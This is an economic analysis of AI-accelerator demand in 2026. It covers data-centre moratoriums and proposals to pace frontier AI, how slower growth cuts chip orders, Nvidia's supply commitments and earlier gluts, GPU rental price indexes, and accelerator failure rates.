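So far this opposition has blocked very little computing capacity. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills for a moratorium, a temporary freeze on new building permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the places most likely to pass one had few projects to lose. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, but developers there were planning less than 5 megawatts. Four Indiana counties that imposed moratoriums had no data centres. When a town rejects a project, the developer often moves it elsewhere.

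That argument is strong for sites due in 2026 and much weaker for later ones. A data centre can take more than four years to open after the land is bought, so a ban passed this November would mostly affect openings around the end of the decade. The restrictions are also spreading to larger places. New York's governor has imposed the first statewide moratorium, which gives regulators up to a year to write new rules. In October a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year freeze. Northern Virginia has long been the world's largest data-centre market, so that bill, if passed, would matter far more than all the Indiana moratoriums together.

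Moratoriums on new data centres would limit spending on buildings first and on chips later. They would also make existing data centres more valuable, because their owners would face less new competition. Chip makers could lose orders if customers had nowhere to put new machines, but machines already running would be in shorter supply. Moratoriums are therefore one of the less likely causes of an accelerator surplus, unless buyers had already ordered the chips.

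### Proposals to pace frontier development

Other political proposals would slow the training of new models without restricting construction. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

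In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out what a law might require. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training it judged too risky. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), so the bill would face opposition close to the White House.

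The waiting period would probably have little direct effect on chip purchases. If a lab used half of its computing for training and research and had to stop all of that work for 90 days a year, it would free about 12% of its computing over the year. The actual proposal is much narrower, since the lab could keep training other models and running experiments without the new model's help. The lab could also use the freed accelerators to serve customers, and would have good reason to while demand exceeds supply. Leaving them idle would save very little under contracts that charge for unused computing. Anthropic disclosed its $900.9 billion of commitments the month after Amodei called for a slowdown, which suggests the company doesn't expect pacing to leave it with machines it can't use.

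Over several years the effect could be larger. Better models have attracted much of the new demand for AI, so if they arrived more slowly, customers might find fewer new uses for it. Labs might also delay building the very large training clusters they want. But slower research would also slow gains in efficiency, so each task would need more computing than it otherwise would.

If the government blocked a major training run for a year or more, the effect on orders would be much more serious. Some of the machines could serve customers instead, but probably not all of them at current rents. Fitzgerald's forecast for 2027 includes a similar exception, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

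## How slower growth in demand cuts chip orders, and what earlier gluts showed

Chip orders can fall steeply even in a year when AI use reaches a record high. Data centre owners buy most of their new machines to expand, so orders depend mainly on how fast use is growing. Economists call this the accelerator principle. The economist John Maurice Clark described it in 1917, using orders for railway cars.

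### Why orders can fall while use is rising

Let K be the number of machines in use, d the share that retires each year, and g the growth that owners want over the year. Then

Orders = growth + replacement = g × K + d × K

Take 100 machines, of which a sixth retire each year. To grow by 60%, owners order 60 machines for expansion and about 17 to replace old ones, or 77 in all. They then have 160 machines, and their next orders depend on how much more they want to grow:

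| Growth wanted in the second year | For expansion | Replacements | Total orders | Change from the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96 | 27 | 123 | +60% |
| 30% | 48 | 27 | 75 | −3% |
| 10% | 16 | 27 | 43 | −44% |
| None | 0 | 27 | 27 | −65% |

Halving the growth rate from 60% to 30% hardly changes orders, because 30% of a larger stock is nearly as many machines. If growth slows to 10%, owners still end the year with more machines than ever, but they order 44% fewer. If use keeps growing by 10% a year, orders grow at the same rate, but they take a little over six years to climb from 43 back to 77.

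Replacement purchases limit the fall in orders, but a mostly new fleet needs few of them. If no machine in the example were old enough to retire, orders would drop from 60 to 16, or 73%. The four hyperscalers have a young fleet. On the rough figures used earlier, they will own $1,530 billion of equipment at the end of 2026 and retire $150 billion of it in 2027. To own 10% more equipment by the end of that year, they would need to spend about $303 billion, 58% less than in 2026.

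Today's shortage would soften the start of such a fall, since suppliers would still have a queue of customers to serve. But the extra orders would end once the queue cleared. Suppose owners have 100 machines and want 120, and demand grows by 10% a year. They would order about 49 machines to catch up within a year, and 35 the year after. Orders would fall 28% even though demand kept growing at the same rate.

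### How a shortage inflates the order book

Buyers have to order earlier when deliveries take longer. A company that installs 100 machines a year and waits six months for each one has 50 on order at any time. If the wait grows to a year, it needs 100 on order, so it orders 150 that year. When the wait shrinks back to six months, it orders only 50. Its orders rise by half and then fall by two-thirds, even though it installs 100 machines every year.

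Double ordering makes the swing in orders larger. Suppose customers need 100 machines, and a supplier that can make only 80 shares them out in proportion to orders. A customer that expects to get 80% of what it asks for will ask for 125% of what it needs. If they all do this, the supplier receives orders for 125 and can fill only 64% of each one, which gives everyone a reason to ask for more next time. If the supplier then builds a factory for 125, it can make a quarter more than anyone needs, and customers cancel their extra orders as soon as deliveries speed up. Companies further up the supply chain add their own safety margins, so the swings grow along the chain. Researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

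Data-centre developers have probably done something similar with their applications for grid power. AI computing is harder to double-order because the large contracts are expensive to leave. But a customer can still sign a binding contract for computing it expects to need, then find that its sales forecast was too high and it can't afford the order.

### Who is buying from Nvidia

Nvidia's revenue was still growing very fast in the quarter to October 25, 2026, when it doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, with $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other customers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to hyperscalers grew 71% year on year, while sales to the other data-centre customers nearly tripled.

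Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, argues that this broad customer base protects Nvidia, since the hyperscalers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's and the neoclouds aren't. That is a good reason for Nvidia to want neocloud customers, but the $47.5 billion still partly depends on the hyperscalers. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that hyperscalers renting from AI clouds had contributed to growth in this category, which also includes industrial companies and other businesses. It also estimated that an unnamed AI research company had contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue by renting computing from Nvidia's customers.

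If hyperscalers cut their orders by 44%, as in the example, and everyone else kept buying at the same rate, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would fall by 25%. If the hyperscalers also stopped renting from neoclouds, revenue would fall further.

Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter, but TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* notes that the quarter includes an extra week. Revenue per week would therefore rise only about 4%, compared with 20% in the previous quarter. The guidance is probably cautious, since Nvidia had forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and took in 7% more. If it beats its forecast by the same margin again, weekly revenue will rise about 12%.

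Nvidia's forecast for the following year is much higher. The company raised its expected growth for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. That implies revenue of about $741 billion, or $185 billion a quarter. Under Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar forecast, the four hyperscalers would increase their spending by only 37% in 2027. To grow by 75%, Nvidia would need a larger share of their budgets, much larger sales to other customers, or higher prices. Higher prices may well contribute, as Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing for that year.

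### What Nvidia and Alphabet have promised to buy

Nvidia doesn't own the factories that make its chips, so it promises to buy memory and manufacturing capacity years ahead. These supply commitments totalled $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. They more than doubled between April and July, then rose by another $111 billion by October.

The last column below gives a sense of the commitments' size by dividing them by Nvidia's cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of making what it sells. The October costs are calculated from the revenue and gross margins that Nvidia reported in November.

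| End of | Supply commitments, $ billion | Cost of revenue in the quarter, $ billion | Quarters of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 20 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 24 | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 29 | 13.4 |

In a year, Nvidia went from ordering less than one year's worth of supply in advance to ordering more than three years' worth, at the current rate of sales. These commitments would be far too large if sales stayed level, but they fit Nvidia's own growth forecast. If annual revenue reached the forecast $741 billion, production would cost about $211 billion, assuming a gross margin of 71.5%, the middle of Nvidia's guidance for the current quarter. At that rate, the $390 billion of commitments would cover less than two years of production.

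Most of the money also falls due fairly soon. Of the $279 billion Nvidia had promised as of July, $92 billion was for the six months to January 2027, $87 billion for the following year, $88 billion for the year after that and $12 billion for later.

Alphabet's purchase commitments of $924 billion are even larger, at about 4.6 times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. They include energy contracts, which can last for decades, and company remarks quoted by Fitzgerald show that they also cover inventory, including TPU systems that Alphabet plans to sell. The total therefore does not represent 4.6 years of chip orders. Adding Alphabet's commitments to Nvidia's could count some of the same memory twice.

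### What they can cancel, and who bears the loss

A hyperscaler can cut its planned orders at no cost until it signs a purchase contract. If it does cut them, Nvidia takes the loss, because it promised years in advance to pay its own suppliers.

Nvidia's agreements let suppliers buy materials according to criteria that Nvidia sets. In some cases Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or change its plans before it places a firm order, although it may have to pay to do so. But it warns in its filing that if demand is lower than expected, "we may be unable to reduce these commitments."

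Deferring is probably easier than cancelling, because the agreements cover future generations of chips as well as current ones. Ordinary memory is easier to resell than a processor already packaged to Nvidia's design, because memory has many possible buyers, including makers of phones and laptops, and the processor has almost none. But the memory might sell for much less than Nvidia had agreed to pay, since Nvidia signed many of these contracts during a shortage.

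Restrictions on sales to China have already shown, on a small scale, that Nvidia can't pass the whole loss back to its suppliers when a product suddenly loses its market. In the spring of 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter for unsold stock and components it had promised to buy, and recovered only $180 million of it in the next. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, it took another $0.4 billion charge for the H200, an older chip that it was licensed to sell in China but mostly couldn't because of Chinese government restrictions.

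A general downturn would involve far larger sums. If Nvidia could neither use nor resell a fifth of its $390 billion of commitments, it would lose $78 billion, about as much as its operating income in the October quarter. It could bear that loss. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter through buybacks and dividends, and it could stop the buybacks at any time.

Nvidia has also promised to rent computing capacity from certain neoclouds that buy its systems, usually for six years. A neocloud can rent the machines to another customer instead if that customer will pay more, so the arrangement costs Nvidia little when rents are high. When rents are low, neoclouds will hold Nvidia to its promise, and it will have to pay for computing it may not need just as its chip sales are falling.

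These agreements came to $36 billion in July. Tunguz puts Nvidia's commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases at $102 billion in October, of which $32 billion was directly with neoclouds. Nvidia's stricter conditions for supporting neoclouds limit its losses in a downturn, but will also reduce the number of chips small neoclouds can buy.

Nvidia also carries some risk on chips it has already sold, because it gives certain large customers longer to pay. Customers owed it $63.1 billion in July, up from $38.5 billion in January, and the average wait for payment rose from 51 days to about 60. Nvidia says the longer terms go to investment-grade customers, so most of the money is probably safe. But the increase is worth watching, because a supplier can keep its sales growing for a while by letting customers pay later.

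Alphabet would bear the loss on any part of its commitments it can't renegotiate. It could recover some of the money by using surplus machines itself, renting them out more cheaply or selling more TPU systems, but it would still owe what it had committed to pay.

### Four earlier gluts

Suppliers of computing and network equipment have gone through this several times. The table gives the approximate size of four cases.

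| Glut | Fall in sales | Fall in prices | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre and network equipment, 2000–2003 | Cisco's revenue fell 36% in two quarters | About 90% for transatlantic capacity | Cisco passed its 2001 revenue in its 2005 financial year |
| Cloud spending pause, 2018–2019 | Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell 20% in two quarters | About 64% for a common memory chip | Nvidia passed its old peak by January 2020 |
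| Graphics cards, 2022 | Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 57% in two quarters | More than half for many cards | Nvidia passed its old peak in spring 2025 |
| Chinese AI data centres, 2024–2025 | No comparable figure | About 58% for renting a server with eight H100s | Unclear |

**Fibre and Cisco.** In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid far more optical fibre than they needed. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or almost thirteenfold a year, when it was roughly doubling every year. Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground, much as better algorithms let an existing accelerator do more work today. By 2002 only a few percent of the fibre in the United States was carrying traffic.

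Traffic kept growing throughout the telecom crash, but not fast enough to justify more fibre. Investment by American telecom companies roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. Many of the companies that built the networks had borrowed heavily. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom in July.

Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was in a position much like Nvidia's. In late 2000 its revenue was growing by more than 50% a year and components were scarce. It committed to buying parts well in advance, while some of its customers placed duplicate orders to secure supply. Orders then collapsed, and in May 2001 Cisco reported a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory, almost half of that quarter's revenue. A charge equal to the same share of Nvidia's quarterly revenue would be about $55 billion.

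Cisco was profitable before the crash and had plenty of cash, so it survived. Its rival Lucent did much worse, partly because it had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of a year's revenue. Lucent's customers were already failing while they owed it money. Nvidia's guarantees for data-centre sites total $108.5 billion, also about a quarter of the revenue it expects this financial year, but their timing is better. Most take effect only as the buildings of the OpenAI campus in Ohio open, starting in the 2029 financial year, and the amount at risk then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

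**The cloud pause.** The mildest of the four cases involved several of the companies that dominate spending now. The largest cloud companies raised their capital expenditure by around 40% in 2018. Growth slowed to about 10% in 2019 as they filled the capacity they had bought. Their annual spending still rose, but Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue fell from $792 million to $634 million between October 2018 and April 2019.

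Memory makers suffered more. They had added capacity during the earlier shortage, and a memory factory is too expensive to leave idle, so they kept producing and prices collapsed. Nvidia's sales recovered within about a year, but the price of the common memory chip in the table took around seven years to return to its 2018 level. Memory is a large part of what Nvidia has now promised to buy, so a similar fall in prices could leave it paying well above the market price, depending on its contract terms.

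People who mined the cryptocurrency ether bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming graphics cards in 2021, when gamers were also short of them. The price of ether fell by about three-quarters between November 2021 and June 2022, which made mining much less profitable. In September 2022 the Ethereum network switched to a system that needs no mining. Demand for video games was also falling as people spent less time at home after the pandemic. Nvidia's quarterly gaming revenue fell from $3.62 billion to $1.57 billion, and the company took $1.34 billion of charges in the July quarter, mainly for inventory.

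Miners also sold their used cards, which competed with new ones, whereas the surplus cable in the fibre glut was buried and could not be moved to another city.

Nvidia had been through a smaller version of the same bust in 2018. Shareholders are still suing over it, alleging that between 2017 and 2018 the company misled them about its inventory in shops and warehouses and about how much demand came from miners. In March 2026 a federal court allowed the case to go ahead as a class action. Nvidia considers a loss reasonably possible but not probable. Investors struggled to separate miners' demand from gamers' until the miners stopped buying. They now face a similar problem in judging how much of the neoclouds' buying depends on one or two labs.

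**Chinese AI data centres.** After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese local governments encouraged companies to build AI data centres, and developers announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. Some of the builders had no experience in computing. One company that bought AI servers was best known for making the food flavouring monosodium glutamate. By early 2025, Chinese news outlets had reported that as much as 80% of the new capacity was idle, though estimates varied a lot. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

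Many of these sites were in remote areas with cheap electricity. That suited companies training their own models, but fewer wanted to after DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could download. Customers who wanted to run existing models needed quick responses, which distant data centres with poor network connections couldn't provide. The government responded by planning a national network to sell the spare capacity, and developers cancelled more than 100 projects.

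At the same time, American export controls were making it hard for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's best chips, so China had a shortage of good computing despite a surplus of badly placed computing. The same could happen elsewhere, with customers queuing for Rubin systems in well-connected cities while older accelerators in remote places stand idle.

### What is different this time

Accelerators age much faster than fibre. A strand laid in 2000 could lie unused for ten years and still carry traffic, so the fibre glut held prices down for a long time. A surplus of chips should clear sooner. Suppose customers need 100 machines, owners have 120, and a sixth of the machines retire each year. If nobody buys anything, the surplus is gone after one year, even with no growth in demand. That would suit owners who can wait, but chip makers would sell nothing that year. The surplus would last longer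 if the fleet were young, because fewer machines would be due for retirement.

The buyers are also richer than the companies that laid fibre, many of which had little income and a lot of debt. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have large businesses outside AI, so they are less likely to go bankrupt and sell their machines at any price. They can also keep buying through a bad year, which would help Nvidia but prolong a surplus.

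However, rich customers can still cut their orders. Nvidia's data-centre sales fell by a fifth in 2019, even though the cloud companies had plenty of money. Some of today's demand comes from companies that are not rich. Neoclouds depend on lenders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend far more on computing than they currently earn. If these companies failed to pay, the effects would look more like those of 2001 than 2019.

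The best argument that this boom is safer is that customers are using the machines. Most of the fibre in the ground in 2001 had never carried any traffic, while Microsoft and Amazon can't supply all the computing that their customers want today. That makes an immediate glut unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about 2028, when Nvidia will still be receiving components it ordered this year. Earlier gluts also followed shortages. Cisco was short of parts a few months before its write-down, and gamers couldn't find graphics cards in 2021.

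## What accelerators rent for, and how the price is measured

A surplus should lower rents before it lowers Nvidia's sales, because an owner can cut an hourly price in a day, while buyers order chips months ahead. Investors therefore watch the GPU-hour price, the rent for one accelerator for one hour, but published figures for the same chip can differ by a third. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 on one measure and $3.53 on another. In early December, published prices for a B200 ranged from $6.62 to $8.92.

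### Spot, on-demand and contracts

Spot, or interruptible, capacity is usually the cheapest to rent because the owner can take the machine back at short notice. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and keep the machine for as long as they want. Contract customers commit for months or years at a privately negotiated price.

The posted on-demand price is a poor guide to a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in the spring of 2026, explains that providers set this price and leave it unchanged for long periods. When demand rises, the machines sell out first and the price jumps later, so the share of machines in use is a better early sign. Spot prices react faster, and some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at AWS that spring.

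Most capacity never reaches either market. Frontier labs sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts (roughly 24,000 or 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips), often before the machines are running. The labs get a lot of computing at once and a say in the cluster's design. The neocloud gets one large customer instead of dozens of small ones, and a contract it can borrow against. Labs often renew older contracts when they expire, so those machines stay off the market too.

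Cluster size matters as well as contract length. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators with fast links between them, while a company that only runs a finished model can often use a few servers. A customer who wants to train can't substitute an isolated server for a slice of a large, fast-linked cluster, even though both may contain the same chips.

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects prices from company disclosures. Customers who committed for longer paid much less. The last column below converts these prices into rents, assuming that there are 480 GB300s per megawatt (the ratio in SemiAnalysis's figures) and that customers pay for every hour of the year.

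| Deal | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rough rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| IREN, three years | more than $20 million | more than $4.75 |
| Nvidia renting from IREN, five years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.40 |
| Microsoft renting from IREN, five years | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

The conversion is crude because the deals cover different chips and the companies don't all count megawatts the same way. The companies also signed at different times, so some of the gap is due to rents rising during 2026.

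Expectations of falling rents could explain much of the rest. If both sides expected rents to fall by 40% a year, a fair five-year price would be 46% of today's rent, the average of 100%, 60%, 36%, 22% and 13%. Under its contract with IREN, Nvidia pays about 47% of CoreWeave's short-term price. But long contracts are not always cheaper. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were so anxious to secure future capacity that they paid more than the on-demand rate.

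### What each index samples

Four publishers produce the best-known rental indexes. Platts, the commodity-pricing arm of S&P Global, is the newest and began publishing on December 1, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). It publishes 16 prices a day, covering four chips, two types of service and two units (dollars per GPU-hour and dollars per million tokens of output). SemiAnalysis describes the sampling methods for its composite in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and Silicon Data lists its other indexes on its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page.

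| Index | What it samples |
|---|---|
| Ornn | Prices in completed rentals |
| Silicon Data | Daily rents by chip, with separate neocloud and hyperscaler series for the H100 and A100 |
| Platts | US on-demand and interruptible rents for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Hourly prices from clouds, marketplaces and brokers, with hyperscalers weighted most heavily |
| SemiAnalysis one-year H100 | A monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers of contracts |

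One reason for the disagreement is that customers often pay less than the advertised price. *What does a B300 cost?* found that B200s rented for an average of $3.82 in private deals in April, 27% below the listed rate of $5.24. The discount on B300s was 22%. SemiAnalysis's composite had the B200 at $3.68 that month, close to the average in private deals, while Ornn's index reached $4.95.

The two H100 figures from October differ by a similar amount, with $2.74 being 22% below $3.53. The lower figure is an index of completed neocloud rentals that gives larger rentals more weight, and the higher is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, so the gap may simply be the usual discount from advertised rates. EconoTimes did not name either publisher, but the method behind the lower figure closely resembles Ornn's.

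*AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026) attributes the December B200 price of $8.92 to Ornn. The $6.62 price is probably SemiAnalysis's, since 中财网 reports that SemiAnalysis's index rose much less over the previous three months. Hyperscalers probably change their posted prices less often than neoclouds do, in which case weighting them heavily would make the composite slower to move.

None of these indexes measures what the whole fleet earns. An owner with five-year contracts collects the same rent until they expire, even if Ornn's index doubles or halves.

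### The H100 since 2023

The H100 has the longest price history of the chips still in wide use. SemiAnalysis's two series, in dollars per GPU-hour, show a long fall and then diverge:

| Period | Composite | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
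| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

In 2023, renting an H100 immediately cost about twice as much as renting one on a one-year contract. That premium shrank as supply caught up and neoclouds with spare machines competed on price to rent them out before Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. The composite fell 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, but the middle of the contract range fell only 43%, so the drop in spot prices overstates what owners with contracts lost.

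Rental prices for newer chips also fell. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, citing the Financial Times, put the B200 at $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and $2.80 later that year.

The middle of the price range for one-year H100 rentals rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling, because Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. Some customers renewed at the rate they had first agreed two or three years earlier. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, but the composite barely moved over those months, so anyone relying on it would have missed the start of the shortage.

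### The steeper rise in newer chips

Rents for newer chips rose much faster. Ornn's figures, in dollars per GPU-hour, were:

| Date in 2026 | B200 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 2.31 | about 2.03 |
| April | 4.95 | about 3.15 |
| May 30 | 6.11 | – |
| Early September | 6.38 | – |
| November peak | about 9.95 | about 7.77 |
| November 23 | 9.07 | 6.53 |
| Early December | 8.92 | – |

By early December, a B200 cost almost four times as much to rent as in March. The rent for an H200 had more than tripled by late November. The November peaks are calculated from the percentage falls reported in SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

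The H200's rise is odd, because it has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H200 at $6.88 and the H100 at $2.95. Large models need a lot of memory, which could explain part of the difference. It may also be that few H200s are rented at short notice, so a handful of deals set the price. The same article reported that the H200's price rose 14.7% in one week.

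The best evidence for the A100, which is older still, is that CoreWeave renewed some for three years at a price typical of one-year deals, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A customer willing to commit to an old chip for three years presumably doesn't expect cheap alternatives to become plentiful. CoreWeave also told investors that prices across its types of accelerator rose about 25% in July.

The B200's rental price fell after peaking on May 30, and traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, thought it unlikely to return to that level, according to TechNews 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By November it was more than 60% above that peak, which is a reason not to read too much into the fall since then.

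### Strong demand or tight credit

The simplest explanation for the rise is that customers wanted more computing than owners could supply, which fits well with machines being sold out. SemiAnalysis attributes the demand to coding agents, image and video generation, and newly funded labs. It argued in the spring that AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers stopped renting.

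Customer spending fits it less well. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that use of AI has surged but growth in spending has slowed sharply as token prices have fallen. The lead economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, told him that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that B200 rents rose 48% from late August to late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. The two prices probably wouldn't have moved so far apart if rents reflected only what final customers would pay for AI. But labs also rent machines for training, which Ramp's figures don't capture.

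The other explanation is tight credit. It limits how many machines neoclouds can add, and it increases rental demand because companies that can't borrow to buy accelerators have to rent them. Rents could then rise even if total demand for computing were growing no faster than before.

Higher interest rates alone can't explain much of the increase. Suppose an accelerator, including its share of the server and building, costs $60,000, lasts five years and is rented 80% of the time. Suppose also that the owner's borrowing cost rises from 7% to 15%. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes roughly that gap between CoreWeave's contract-backed debt and its plain bonds. The owner's annual cost would rise by about $3,270, adding 47 cents to the hourly rent the owner needs, but the B200's hourly rent rose by more than $6. Credit could be the main cause only if lenders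 were refusing to fund machines altogether.

SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* says that most banks still insist on a customer or guarantor with an investment-grade rating, which favours five-year deals with hyperscalers over one-year deals with start-ups. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), SemiAnalysis also argued in December that large labs and hyperscalers, which could raise money more easily, had locked up nearly all the new chips in long contracts. Everyone else had to bid for what was left. This explains well why short-term rents rose so far above long-term ones, but it still depends on strong demand from the labs.

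The timing also suggests that credit was not the original cause of the rise in rents. H100 contract prices were already rising in January, nine months before the scare over CoreWeave's bonds. B300 rents peaked in mid-October, when the scare came, and had fallen 24% by late November on Ornn's index. Credit could still affect rents later, because any machines that neoclouds failed to order in October would mostly have arrived in 2027.

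High server prices also held back supply. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026 server makers raised prices by much more than their memory costs had risen, so some operators delayed or abandoned projects. Such projects might have failed even if a lender had been willing to finance them.

The ratio of rent to the price of a new server would be the most useful figure for telling whether a rise in rents comes from demand or from a shortage of credit. Strong demand would raise both prices, because customers would compete to buy servers as well as to rent them. If credit were short, rents would rise while servers went unsold, because the companies that wanted them couldn't borrow the money to buy them. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported unsold servers in November, but rents were falling at the same time, which suggests a sudden increase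 in supply rather than a lack of loans.

It would also help to know how many neocloud projects had customers ready to sign but couldn't find a lender, and whether renters switch to buying when loans become easier to get. A wave of new lending should lower rents once the machines arrive if scarce credit is the main thing keeping rents up, but if the main cause is strong demand, customers should fill those machines at close to current rents.

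### Are large and small clusters moving apart?

On December 4, SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most of the contracts. It attributed the fall to new supply, not weaker demand. Nvidia and several partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX, which runs Elon Musk's AI business, is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out. New US export rules have also put about 300 megawatts, previously rented to overseas customers, back on the market. Even excluding SpaceX's capacity, the rest would hold about 430,000 chips, at 480 GB300s per megawatt.

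Musk replied that the average combined two separate markets. He said rents for large clusters with fast links were still rising sharply, while clusters of fewer than about 5,000 accelerators without fast links were getting cheaper. Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said companies that wanted at least 1,024 accelerators couldn't find enough even when they offered more than November's prices, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). For clusters of 1,024 to about 5,000 accelerators, the two accounts agree only if Baker was describing clusters with fast links.

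There is good evidence that rents for small clusters have fallen. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups had more servers than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

There is much less evidence that large clusters are getting more expensive. SpaceX's new rate is close to the $11.46 that Cape Fear Advisors calculates Google pays it. The new rate is about twice the $5.27 that Anthropic pays, perhaps because Anthropic's machines are older. Small customers used to pay more than Google and no longer do, which shows small-cluster rents falling towards a large customer's rather than large-cluster rents rising.

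Two other deals fit Musk's account poorly. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate at the time. The H200 is, however, two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. SemiAnalysis also says that customers can now book up to 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price.

A cluster's start date may therefore matter as much as its size. Musk was looking for machines to run Grok, his company's AI model, so that SpaceX could keep more of its own for training. He would accept only GB300s that were already running. Large clusters that are available today can be scarce even while prices fall for clusters that open in February.

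Musk and Baker also have an interest in the answer, since SpaceX rents out large clusters and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia. SemiAnalysis isn't neutral either, because it arranges some rentals itself. The indexes sort rents by chip, type of provider or length of contract, but not by cluster size, so for now the claim that large clusters are getting more expensive rests mostly on what Musk and Baker say.

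## How long an accelerator stays worth running

When rents fall, the owner of an older accelerator has to decide whether to keep it running. Its economic life ends when the owner would make more money by switching it off or replacing it. Its physical life, which ends when it breaks, rarely affects the decision. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost. Investors have argued since late 2025 about whether AI companies use accounting lives longer than the chips' economic lives.

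### How often accelerators break

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects failure records from several large clusters. The operators of Delta, an American research cluster, physically replaced 0.36% of their A100s and 0.82% of their H100s per year. The H100 figure comes from 608 chips over 146 days, which implies only two replacements, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 3%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, an older Nvidia chip, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a serious type of memory error.

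The often-quoted failure rate of about 9% a year probably comes from a misreading of Meta's records. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days, and faulty accelerators or their memory caused 220 of them. Those 220 faults equate to about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips, but a restart fixes most memory errors. A lender that repossesses a cluster should therefore find far fewer dead chips than a 9% failure rate would produce.

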